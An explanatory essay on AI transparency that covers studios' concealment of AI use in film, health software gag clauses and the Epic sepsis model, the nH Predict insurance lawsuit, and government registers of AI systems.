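Crew members would often know when a studio has used AI, but they have their own reasons to stay quiet. No Film School's *Hollywood's AI Secret Is Out, According to Janice Min* relays Min's account of visual effects workers who are weeks away from losing their homes because the work has dried up. Workers in that position are unlikely to embarrass a possible employer, whether or not they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

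### What happens to people who admit it

*The Brutalist* is the usual example of the backlash studios risk by disclosing AI use. People were furious when its editor said he had used AI to improve the lead actors' Hungarian accents, according to The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies*. The film still won Oscars. The reaction was worse in May 2026, when Amazon MGM approved *Punky Duck*, an animated series made with AI. Its director abandoned it two days later after receiving death threats.

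Threats like these are a good reason to protect the people who operate the tools, but a weaker reason to hide the tools themselves, since a studio can say that a film contains AI-generated shots without naming who made them. Cases involving threats are also the ones that make the news. But Jon Erwin, who directed *Young Washington*, talks freely about using AI to put his actors beside a raging torrent, and The Economist mentions no outcry.

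Experiments give a better idea of how people react in general. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 of them with more than 5,000 participants. In each one, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

| Who judged | What they learned | Fall in trust |
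|---|---|---|
| Students | A professor used AI for grading | 16 percent |
| Investors | A firm's adverts disclosed the use of AI | 18 percent |
| Clients | A graphic designer used AI | 20 percent |

Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked its work. Trust still fell, and it also fell among people who used AI often. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), their own essay, adds that a positive view of technology made the effect slightly smaller. Schilke and Reimann think trust falls because people expect human effort in writing, thinking and inventing, so work seems less legitimate once its author credits a machine.

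Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI, for example with a detector. The researchers conclude that disclosing AI use may still be the better policy. But that depends on how likely exposure is, and a studio may well judge that nobody will find out how it made a particular shot.

Of these cases, the one involving graphic designers is closest to film. Even there, lower trust may not reduce sales, since a viewer may think less of a director and still buy a ticket. According to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, a second team found a similar effect in two experiments on AI-written news. However, readers need to trust a news story in a way that they don't need to trust a thriller.

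The penalty also depends on what researchers measure. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments changed readers' minds about as much when they were labeled as written by AI as when they were labeled as written by a human expert. Perhaps audiences that disapprove of AI in principle will still enjoy a film made with it, which would make the studios' fear somewhat exaggerated.

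Ordinary employees hide their use of AI too. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more than half of employees said they had concealed it or presented AI's work as their own. Some may have feared the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured, and others may have been breaking their employer's rules. An executive who asks staff which shots involved AI may therefore get an incomplete answer.

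### Why silence can pay

Suppose, with invented figures, that two studios each release a film made partly with AI. Each film would earn 100 if audiences had no doubts about it. A studio that discloses its AI use loses 20. A studio that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being exposed and losing 50, so it loses 5 on average. Each silent studio also makes audiences more suspicious of films in general, which costs both studios 10 each. The table shows what one studio earns on average with this risk of exposure and with a higher one.

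| The studio's choice | 10% risk, rival discloses | 10% risk, rival is silent | 30% risk, rival discloses | 30% risk, rival is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Stay silent | 85 | 75 | 75 | 65 |

When the risk is 10 percent, a studio earns 5 more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay silent and earn 75 each, although they would earn 80 each if both disclosed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both studios would gain from a rule that required them to disclose.

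When the risk is 30 percent, disclosure leaves a studio 5 better off than concealment in either case. At 20 percent, the two choices are equal. If the risk stayed at 10 percent, disclosure would become the better choice if the fine for concealment were more than 50, or if the audience's penalty for disclosure fell from 20 to below 15.

That penalty may fall without any rule. Schilke and Reimann say it could fade as AI becomes more common, and they recommend that workplaces treat AI as normal and legitimate. Each studio that talks openly about AI may then reduce the penalty for the next one that does.

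The studios' interest in a common rule depends on the general suspicion. Without that suspicion, two silent studios would earn 95 each and have good reason to oppose a rule that left them with 80, though viewers might still want one. If a rule requires disclosure but doesn't make exposure more likely or more costly, silence remains the better choice for studios.

### What the union contracts require

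Hollywood's unions have negotiated their own AI rules, but these mostly cover what a studio must tell its employees. According to the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the writers' current contract runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030 and keeps the AI terms the guild won in 2023. A company must tell a writer if any material it gives her came from AI or includes AI-generated text. It can't require her to use AI, and she needs the company's consent to use it. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists no duty to tell the audience about AI use.

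The disclosure rule protects pay and credit. If a company hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must treat her as the first writer and can't pay her only a rewrite fee. A company could therefore save money by passing off an AI draft as a person's work, and the writer might struggle to prove it from the script alone. The guild asks members who come across AI on a job to report it.

The guild can also ask each company to meet at least twice a year and explain how it uses and plans to use generative AI in making films. These meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The new contract carries over the 2023 terms unless the parties amended them (WGA (2026)). The confidentiality agreements cover what companies tell the union, not what happens on set. They may make companies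 more willing to answer frankly, but they also mean that the guild could learn about a studio's plans and be unable to warn the public.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, approved its contract with 91.4 percent in favour, Screen Daily reported. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030, and its strictest disclosure rule concerns "Synthetics". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) defines a Synthetic as a figure made with generative AI that gives the clear impression of being a real performer, in a role for which the producer has hired no human. The definition excludes figures that are recognisable as an identifiable performer or voiced by a human, so an AI-generated character with a human voice seems to fall outside the rule.

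A producer who wants to use a Synthetic must notify the union and bargain over it. Producers also say they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. RedShark News reports that critics inside the union think this test is too vague to enforce. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than a human actor would have earned. The chance of larger damages raises the cost of concealment, which is one of the changes that would make disclosure worthwhile in the invented example. A Synthetic in a leading role would also be quite hard to hide from the union, because its members play all the other parts.

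Under directors' 2026 contract, production companies must now also tell them in advance if the directors will have to use AI. The contract reinforces directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage as well, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an overview by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers.

These contracts make it more likely that someone outside management knows about the AI, which has to happen before any report can reach the public. They do little for viewers, who still depend on a writer, actor or director deciding to speak publicly.

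### Rules that inform the audience

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences had an unusual chance to change studios' incentives, because studios badly want the Oscars it awards. It considered requiring films that compete for Oscars to disclose their use of AI. It settled on a rule that AI neither helps nor harms a film's chances of a nomination, according to Fox News' *Artists say AI is taking their identity away*. That may make it slightly safer for studios to disclose their use of AI, but they still lose nothing by keeping it secret.

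Video games have a stronger disclosure rule, at least on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has asked developers whether their games contain AI-generated material, including art, text and sound made during development and anything the game generates during play. Valve shows much of the answer on the game's page, where buyers can read it before they pay. In early 2026 it clarified that the question covers material that players see or hear, not tools that help developers work faster.

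Every developer who sells on Steam has to say whether they used AI, so in principle an honest developer isn't the only one disclosing it. But Valve relies heavily on the developer's word, because it can examine a finished game before release but can't watch the artists at work. Players sometimes spot mistakes, such as a hand with the wrong number of fingers, but these get rarer as the tools improve.

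The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule for film. Article 50 requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty begins on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying only the article's separate requirement that AI toolmakers add machine-readable marks to their systems' output.

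Films have a lighter duty to disclose AI use. The maker of an obviously artistic or fictional work need only disclose that it contains AI-generated or altered content, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in the credits would probably be enough. An AI-generated dragon needs no label, because viewers know it isn't real. An actor's altered accent is harder to classify, because the voice belongs to a real person and the audience believes he is speaking that way.

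| Rule | Who receives the information | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' contract | The writer who gets AI material; the guild, in confidence | The writer and the guild |
| Actors' contract | The union, before a producer uses a Synthetic | The union, through arbitration |
| Directors' contract | The director, in advance | The director |
| Steam's rule | Buyers | Valve, mainly from the developer's own answers, and players |
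| Article 50 of the AI Act | Viewers | National authorities |

A company that breaks Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large studio, that could easily exceed what it would lose by disclosing. The chance of getting caught is a weaker deterrent, because an official can't tell from the finished film whether an actor learned his accent or a program supplied it. She would need the production's files, or a crew member to tell her they were worth requesting.

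## Gag clauses in hospital software, and the US law against them

Whether a film crew member can talk about AI on set depends on her contract. For hospital software, the US Congress has tried the most direct remedy for gag clauses, which is to override them by law. A 2016 law bars makers of certified health software from restricting what people say about their products, including the AI tools they build into that software. The law doesn't cover health insurers, whose software can affect patients just as much.

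### What hospitals signed

Hospitals keep notes, test results and prescriptions in electronic health records, and staff use the same software to order drugs and read warnings. A badly designed screen can hurt a patient. If it shows a child's weight in pounds beside a box meant for kilograms, a hurried doctor may order more than twice the right dose. Other hospitals with the same software probably have the same screen, so a warning from the first hospital to notice the problem would help the others.

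Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Kreda, a software designer, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2009 that contracts hindered such warnings. According to RT Magazine's *HIT Manufacturers Deserve More Liability for Medical Errors*, Koppel said most contracts barred hospitals from openly disclosing problems caused by the software, even to other customers using the same product. Some companies also treated screen layouts as their intellectual property, so a doctor might need permission to publish a screenshot of a confusing screen, which is hard to describe in words.

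Koppel and Kreda objected just as strongly to the liability terms. Under a "hold harmless" clause, a hospital agrees not to hold the software company responsible for harm to patients, even if the software is faulty. Companies defended this by arguing that a trained clinician, the "learned intermediary" between the software and the patient, should catch the software's errors. It is reasonable to expect a doctor to recognise an absurd dose, but not to notice that an allergy warning never appeared. Gag clauses and "hold harmless" clauses reinforce each other, because a company that doesn't pay for the harm, and whose other customers don't hear about it, has less reason to fix the fault.

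CAP Today's *Newsbytes* reported in 2011 that the American Medical Informatics Association had called hold-harmless clauses unethical. A reply on The Health Care Blog argued that a seller's contract is only an opening bid, which a hospital can negotiate. The best evidence of what hospitals accepted is a set of 11 contracts that Politico obtained in 2015 through public-records requests, from hospitals and health systems in New York City, California and Florida. The contracts covered six of the biggest suppliers, and all but one contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public, according to the extract in MyHealth Magazine. If large public hospital systems could not or did not negotiate these clauses away, a small rural hospital probably had little chance. But 11 contracts are too few to show how common the clauses were nationally, and Politico could not use the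 same requests to get private hospitals' contracts.

According to Penn Medicine, Koppel and Kreda had suggested that professional bodies oppose blanket hold-harmless clauses, that Congress give software companies safety responsibilities like those of carmakers, and that the law make it easier to disclose faults that endanger patients. The federal rule that followed made such disclosure easier. It has no provision on liability, so a company that may no longer be able to hide a fault can still ask the hospital to bear the cost.

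### What the Cures Act rule protects

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set seven conditions that companies must meet to have their health software certified. In 2020, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, issued a detailed rule for the condition on communications. The rule's text is in *§ 170.403 Communications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

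The rule protects communication, including screenshots and video, about six subjects: the software's usability, its security, its ability to work with other systems, users' experiences with it, how they have used it, and the developer's business practices in exchanging health records.

The law fully protects some disclosures, even of confidential information and trade secrets. People can make legally required disclosures and tell government agencies about cybersecurity threats or unlawful practices. They can report hazards to agencies, to the bodies that accredit hospitals and to patient safety organisations, which collect and study reports of medical errors. They can also tell ONC that a developer has broken the certification rules.

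The developer may impose a few restrictions on communication for any other purpose, such as warning a colleague or writing a journal article. The table applies them to an invented case in which a hospital pharmacist discovers the problem with pounds and kilograms.

| What somebody does | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| The pharmacist sends a patient safety organisation a full account, including confidential manuals | Nothing |
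| She emails a screenshot to another hospital | Require her to send only the screenshots she needs, and not to alter them except by resizing or adding notes |
| She posts a video of the screen | Require her to show only the relevant part, and only what screenshots can't convey |
| She publishes some of the underlying code | Forbid it |
| She describes a fault that she knows about only from testing an unreleased version for the developer | Forbid it until the release |
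| The developer's own engineer tells a newspaper about the fault | Forbid it |
| The same engineer reports the hazard to a government agency | Nothing |

In the last row, the developer's staff and contractors have a right that California's SB 53 mostly withholds from contractors at AI companies. The engineer also doesn't have to show that the fault could injure 50 people or that anyone broke a law.

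The rule allows developers to keep "non-user-facing aspects" secret. A hospital could therefore publish how often an AI warning was right, but the developer could probably stop it from publishing the formula behind the warning. Cofone and Strandburg made a similar distinction between a system's errors and its workings. A developer may also protect its intellectual property, but only as far as necessary, and it can't forbid a public display that copyright law would treat as fair use. Most screenshots that illustrate a fault should qualify as fair use.

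The rule has two large gaps. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that it governs only developers' conduct, and only for certified software. A hospital that bought its software from another company can still tell its nurses to keep quiet about it. An uncertified company that sells the hospital a separate AI tool can include a gag clause, or restrict testing in its terms of service as makers of general AI models do.

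### Old contracts and penalties

Hospitals had signed thousands of contracts by 2020, and renegotiating them all at once would have been slow. ONC instead barred developers from enforcing the old gag clauses and required them to remove each one when they next renewed the contract or changed it for another reason. Until then, a developer must tell affected customers in writing every year that it won't enforce the clause.

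The yearly notice may reach people who would otherwise obey a void clause, such as a hospital lawyer who tells a doctor not to publish a screenshot. But the notice goes to the hospital, as the customer, and the rule doesn't require the hospital to pass it on to the doctor.

Under the enforcement rules in the eCFR, a developer that seriously breaks the certification rules can have its product's certification suspended or terminated, or be banned from certifying products. Certification is legally voluntary, but hospitals need it to take part in some programmes under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based doctors used certified software.

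Withdrawing certification may be too severe a penalty to use often. If ONC did this to a major product because of one bad clause, hundreds of hospitals that had done nothing wrong might have to replace their records system. A developer could reasonably expect a warning and a chance to correct the contract. The law firm McDermott reports in its *Information Blocking Archives* that regulators are now issuing notices of nonconformity to developers of certified software. It also describes action on information blocking, in which companies obstruct the exchange of patients' records, but doesn't connect the notices to gag clauses.

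Companies have changed what they tell customers. In its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*, for example, ModMed lists all six protected subjects and acknowledges that it can't restrict communication about them except where the rule allows it. This shows compliance on paper, but it doesn't show that more doctors have reported faults.

Like Delaware's law on data centre agreements, the rule lets people speak but doesn't require them to. It would be hard to measure whether reporting or research increased. The rule doesn't require anyone to count hazard reports or published screenshots, and it took effect during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how hospitals worked and what researchers studied. A study might compare reports about certified and uncertified products before and after 2020, although the two kinds of product differ in other ways.

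### The test of Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, one of the largest makers of health records software, sells hospitals a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's record and can alert staff when the score is high. Hospitals were using it widely before independent researchers published a large test of it.

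Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 percent. For each stay, the researchers compared the scores calculated before sepsis began with whether the patient developed it.

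Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic's own documents reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

The researchers also checked what would happen if the hospital set an alert at a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended. Scaled down to 1,000 hospital stays, their results look like this:

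| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors may well start to ignore alerts that are wrong so often. Some of the correct alerts would also have been redundant because staff had already begun treatment. Only 7 percent of patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

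Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but said its definition relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Billing codes record diagnoses that clinicians have already made, so a model that learns from them may partly learn to spot sepsis that staff have already noticed, and then seem more accurate at giving early warnings than it is.

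The study covered one hospital system, and the model may have worked better elsewhere, but a warning tool has to work on the patients of each hospital that buys it. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and the data the model used, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before relying on it. These changes addressed several of the Michigan team's concerns, so the study probably contributed to them.

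A gag clause may have had nothing to do with how long this took. There was no result to hide until somebody did the test, which required thousands of patient records, statistical expertise and a hospital willing to examine a product it had bought. The Cures Act rule helps researchers publish such a study, but it doesn't help them find out how a model works or how its developer tested it.

### Labels for predictive tools

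A second federal rule dealt with that problem. From January 2025, ONC required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as "source attributes". They covered who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how the developer tested it, how well it worked and its known risks. People often call such a list a "model card". Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

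The developer writes the label, so it wouldn't have settled the argument over sepsis. Epic could have listed its own figures of 0.76 to 0.83 in good faith. But a hospital could have seen from the label how Epic defined sepsis and asked before buying whether that definition suited its patients.

In October 2026 ONC issued a rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements from December 28. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the reasons. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the people who needed the labels were those who buy a hospital's software and check its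 safety.

The objection is convincing, since an aircraft's maintenance log is useful to mechanics even if few passengers read it. Nonalgorithmic adds that many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which would leave only the discrimination rules. Those rules can catch a tool that works worse for one group of patients, but may miss one that works badly for everyone.

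The cost argument is hard to assess. ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The total is also the present value of savings that continue forever. The yearly saving is $108.1 million, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), and only part of that can come from dropping the labels.

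ONC did change other parts of the plan. It had proposed removing 34 criteria, according to *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. The EHR Association (2026), the software makers' trade group, welcomed the final version and said ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

HTI-5 appears to leave the ban on gag clauses unchanged. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the new rule, lists changes to five other conditions for developers, but not to the one on communications. The rule may still weaken the ban indirectly. A developer would struggle to call a tool's training data and test results non-user-facing while the software shows them to its users. The developer has a better argument for keeping this information secret once it appears only in a private document for the buyer.

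Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and again with each update. A large hospital group can probably get them, and a contract that requires disclosure is better than one that forbids it. Smaller hospitals have less bargaining power, and even a hospital that gets the facts learns only about its own supplier's tools. Under the federal requirement, every customer could see the same kind of information and compare products.

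### Insurers and nH Predict

The Cures Act rule doesn't bind health insurers unless they also develop certified software. A hospital's predictive tool advises staff on how to treat a patient, while an insurer's tool can influence whether the patient gets the care a doctor has already recommended.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another family sued the parent company, UnitedHealth Group, over an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

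The families allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction to refuse care its policies covered. The company has called nH Predict a "care-support tool". STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and Potter adds that employees who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, employees who thought a patient needed another week had good reason not to say so. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the system went into use, which fits the allegation but doesn't prove that the software caused the rise.

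The complaint alleges, in two widely repeated figures, that patients won about 90 percent of their appeals and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The lawsuit bases its widely quoted "90 percent error rate" on the first figure, so that rate covers only the denials that patients appealed. If both figures are right, out of 10,000 denials patients would have appealed 20 and won 18, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest may be lower, but it could still be high.

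According to Potter, private Medicare plans across the industry, known as Medicare Advantage, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of those refusals and won more than 80 percent of the appeals, so a high reversal rate is normal for these plans. The alleged appeal rate is more unusual, at about a sixtieth of the industry's, although the two rates may not count the same kinds of decision.

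The families had to sue to get UnitedHealth's internal records. On March 9, 2026, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to produce many of them, granting at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Cofone notes in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that the order covered policies, training materials, employee performance records and the work of the company's internal AI review board, but not source code. He argues that a count of approvals and denials would have raised concern years earlier without revealing how the software works.

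The order gives the documents to the families' lawyers but not to the public, and the court has not decided whether the allegations are true. In the summer, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. The families replied in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. A settlement could still keep much of the evidence private.

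Outsiders have learned more, and sooner, about an AI experiment that the government runs itself. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, in a pilot called WISeR, and pays the software companies partly from the money that denials save. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the pilot's records under public-records law. Nonalgorithmic reports that, according to those records, the government demanded corrections from four of the six companies in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. The government had not told the public about these demands.

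In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians then approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not, which raised the total to 84 percent. The Lokken family has spent three years trying to get figures like these from UnitedHealth, which doesn't have to answer public-records requests because it is a private company.

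## Government registers of AI systems

The law requires organisations to list their AI systems in a government register even if their suppliers object. It should therefore not take a leak or a lawsuit to find out which systems are in use, but California's first register had no entries.

### California's empty inventory

A 2023 law, AB 302, requires California's technology department to survey state agencies every year and report their "high-risk automated decision systems" to the legislature. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) covers the first survey. Of 204 agencies, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

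The law defines an automated decision system broadly, as one that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. Because the system only has to assist human judgement, an agency can't avoid the definition by having an official make the final decision. A system is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on access to housing, education, work, credit or health care, or in criminal justice. Spam filters, calculators and databases don't count as automated decision systems.

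Critics soon named systems that seemed to fit. CalMatters (2025), a California news site, pointed to COMPAS, which the state prison service uses to score inmates and which earlier reporting had described as racially biased. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for signs of fraud. Over Christmas 2020, the department paused payments to 1.1 million people, and a state analysis later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

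The empty list can be explained without a secrecy clause, because agencies interpreted the definition themselves and the technology department passed on their answers. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that even when an agency has a contract for a system, "we don't know how or if they're using it". The employment department would not say whether it still used the fraud software, because it thought the information could help criminals. The governor had also ordered a separate list of high-risk generative AI, but the technology department refused to release it. One of the department's officials called publication an unnecessary security risk.

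### Six systems a year later

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026 and lists six systems in use.

| System | User | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prison service | Scores an inmate's needs, partly from an interview, to plan rehabilitation |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Prison service | Predicts, on a scale of 1 to 5, the risk of a new felony arrest within three years |
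| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Prison service | Recommends how to punish a parole violation, and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Rates students' behaviour during online exams for signs of cheating |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote an essay |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment department | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

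Most of these systems were not new. The prison service had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The technology department said it found more systems this time because it had examined the answers more thoroughly and met with agencies.

Some entries would be useful to the people affected. A prisoner can learn that a score of 5 on the Static Risk Assessment excludes him from the state's community re-entry programmes. He can also learn that the prison service can't change an automated score, so he has to appeal to the county that reported his criminal record. Students accused of using AI can cite the university's acknowledgement that outside studies have found false positives, especially for non-native English speakers.

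However, the entries contain no error rates. The employment department says it monitors false positives in its fraud software but doesn't publish the number, and Cofone and Strandburg's test for secrecy depends on figures like that. Still, the department has now named the supplier and listed the kinds of data the software uses, including criminal records and the location of claimants' phones. This makes it harder to defend the department's earlier refusal even to confirm that it used the software.

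The technology department's checks can also catch only mistaken entries, not missing ones. It interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system, and six of them then withdrew all their entries. Most of the withdrawals seem reasonable, such as a traffic research tool that makes no decisions about individuals. But the inventory describes no similar interviews with another 165 agencies that had reported nothing from the start. The state could look for missing entries by searching its purchase records for software that scores or ranks people, then asking each buyer whether the software is in use.

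The law doesn't cover large parts of government, including the courts, the University of California, school districts and local police. KPBS also notes that the inventory omits Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and California State University's contract for ChatGPT. These omissions may be legitimate, since a drafting assistant doesn't normally make decisions about people. The reporting duty is due to end in 2029, though a bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719* (2026) would extend it until 2032.

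### Three larger registers

The United Kingdom, the US federal government and the European Union have each created a register with wider coverage. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), public bodies fill in and publish a form for each tool. US agencies list their "use cases", the particular jobs for which they use or plan to use AI, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems that covers private companies' products as well as government tools.

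| | UK's ATRS | US federal inventory | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Central government departments, and public bodies linked to them that deal with the public | Federal agencies | Suppliers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them |
| What is exempt | Tools with no effect on the public, and information exempt from freedom of information law | Defence, intelligence and most basic research | Private companies' use of a system; police and migration entries are not public |
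| Who checks | The department itself, with a central team to advise | The agency itself, with occasional audits by inspectors general | National authorities, after the supplier has classified its own system |
| Latest count | 125 records (April 2026) | 3,611 uses, of which 445 are "high-impact" (April 2026) | No compulsory entries before December 2027 |

The British and American totals measure different things. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires records only for tools that have reached at least the pilot stage and either significantly influence decisions that affect the public or interact with the public directly. The American list includes plans, research projects, back-office software and tools that agencies have retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*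 (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, about half.

Growth in government AI use is also hard to measure. Global Government Forum calculates that the number of uses listed by US federal agencies rose by 105 percent in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 percent. The forum counts 1,757 uses in 2024 and Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130, so they probably used different versions of that year's list. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the agency's actual use hadn't changed much and that it had started counting research projects it used to leave out. Brookings thinks real adoption has grown too, but a regulator couldn't tell from the totals how much.

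The UK has made the most progress on its backlog. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, it promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year, and it did so. The promise did not cover tools that departments had not yet identified, or the public bodies linked to those departments. Local councils and police forces don't have to file records. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

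British departments can leave out of a record whatever they could lawfully withhold from a freedom of information request. If a department would refuse to confirm or deny that a tool exists, it publishes no record. A reader who finds no entry can't tell whether the department has no such tool or has one that it won't acknowledge. According to the policy, such cases are likely to be rare, and departments should give a vaguer description rather than leave a blank. The policy also warns them not to apply the exemption for commercial interests too broadly, because most of these tools involve an outside supplier and broad use of the exemption could empty the register.

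### How agencies rule their own systems out

US agencies must apply extra safeguards, such as testing before deployment, to high-impact uses of AI and report those safeguards in the inventory. Under President Biden, the equivalent rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed the rules to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome.

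If a program gives a benefit claim a fraud score of 92 out of 100 and an official rejects the claim after looking at it for two minutes, the score obviously influenced her, but the agency can say that her judgement was the principal basis for the decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, said it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision. California's definition is close to that, but its agencies reported nothing even under this broader wording, so a good definition isn't enough when each agency applies it to itself.

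Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years. Agencies kept 175 of them in the stricter category, moved 32 out of it, and moved only eight into it. The 32 include nine that the Department of Justice uses in law enforcement. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test as the reason for removing more than half of the 32.

Agencies have a reason to avoid labeling a use high-impact, because the label creates more work for them. In April 2026 they had to make certain high-impact uses meet the minimum safeguards or stop them. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around then, in some cases by removing the high-impact label. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

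How AI for screening job applicants is classified depends heavily on who interprets the rules. California State University reported a customised screening chatbot as high-risk, although only one campus had tried it and had already dropped it. In August 2026, however, the federal Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

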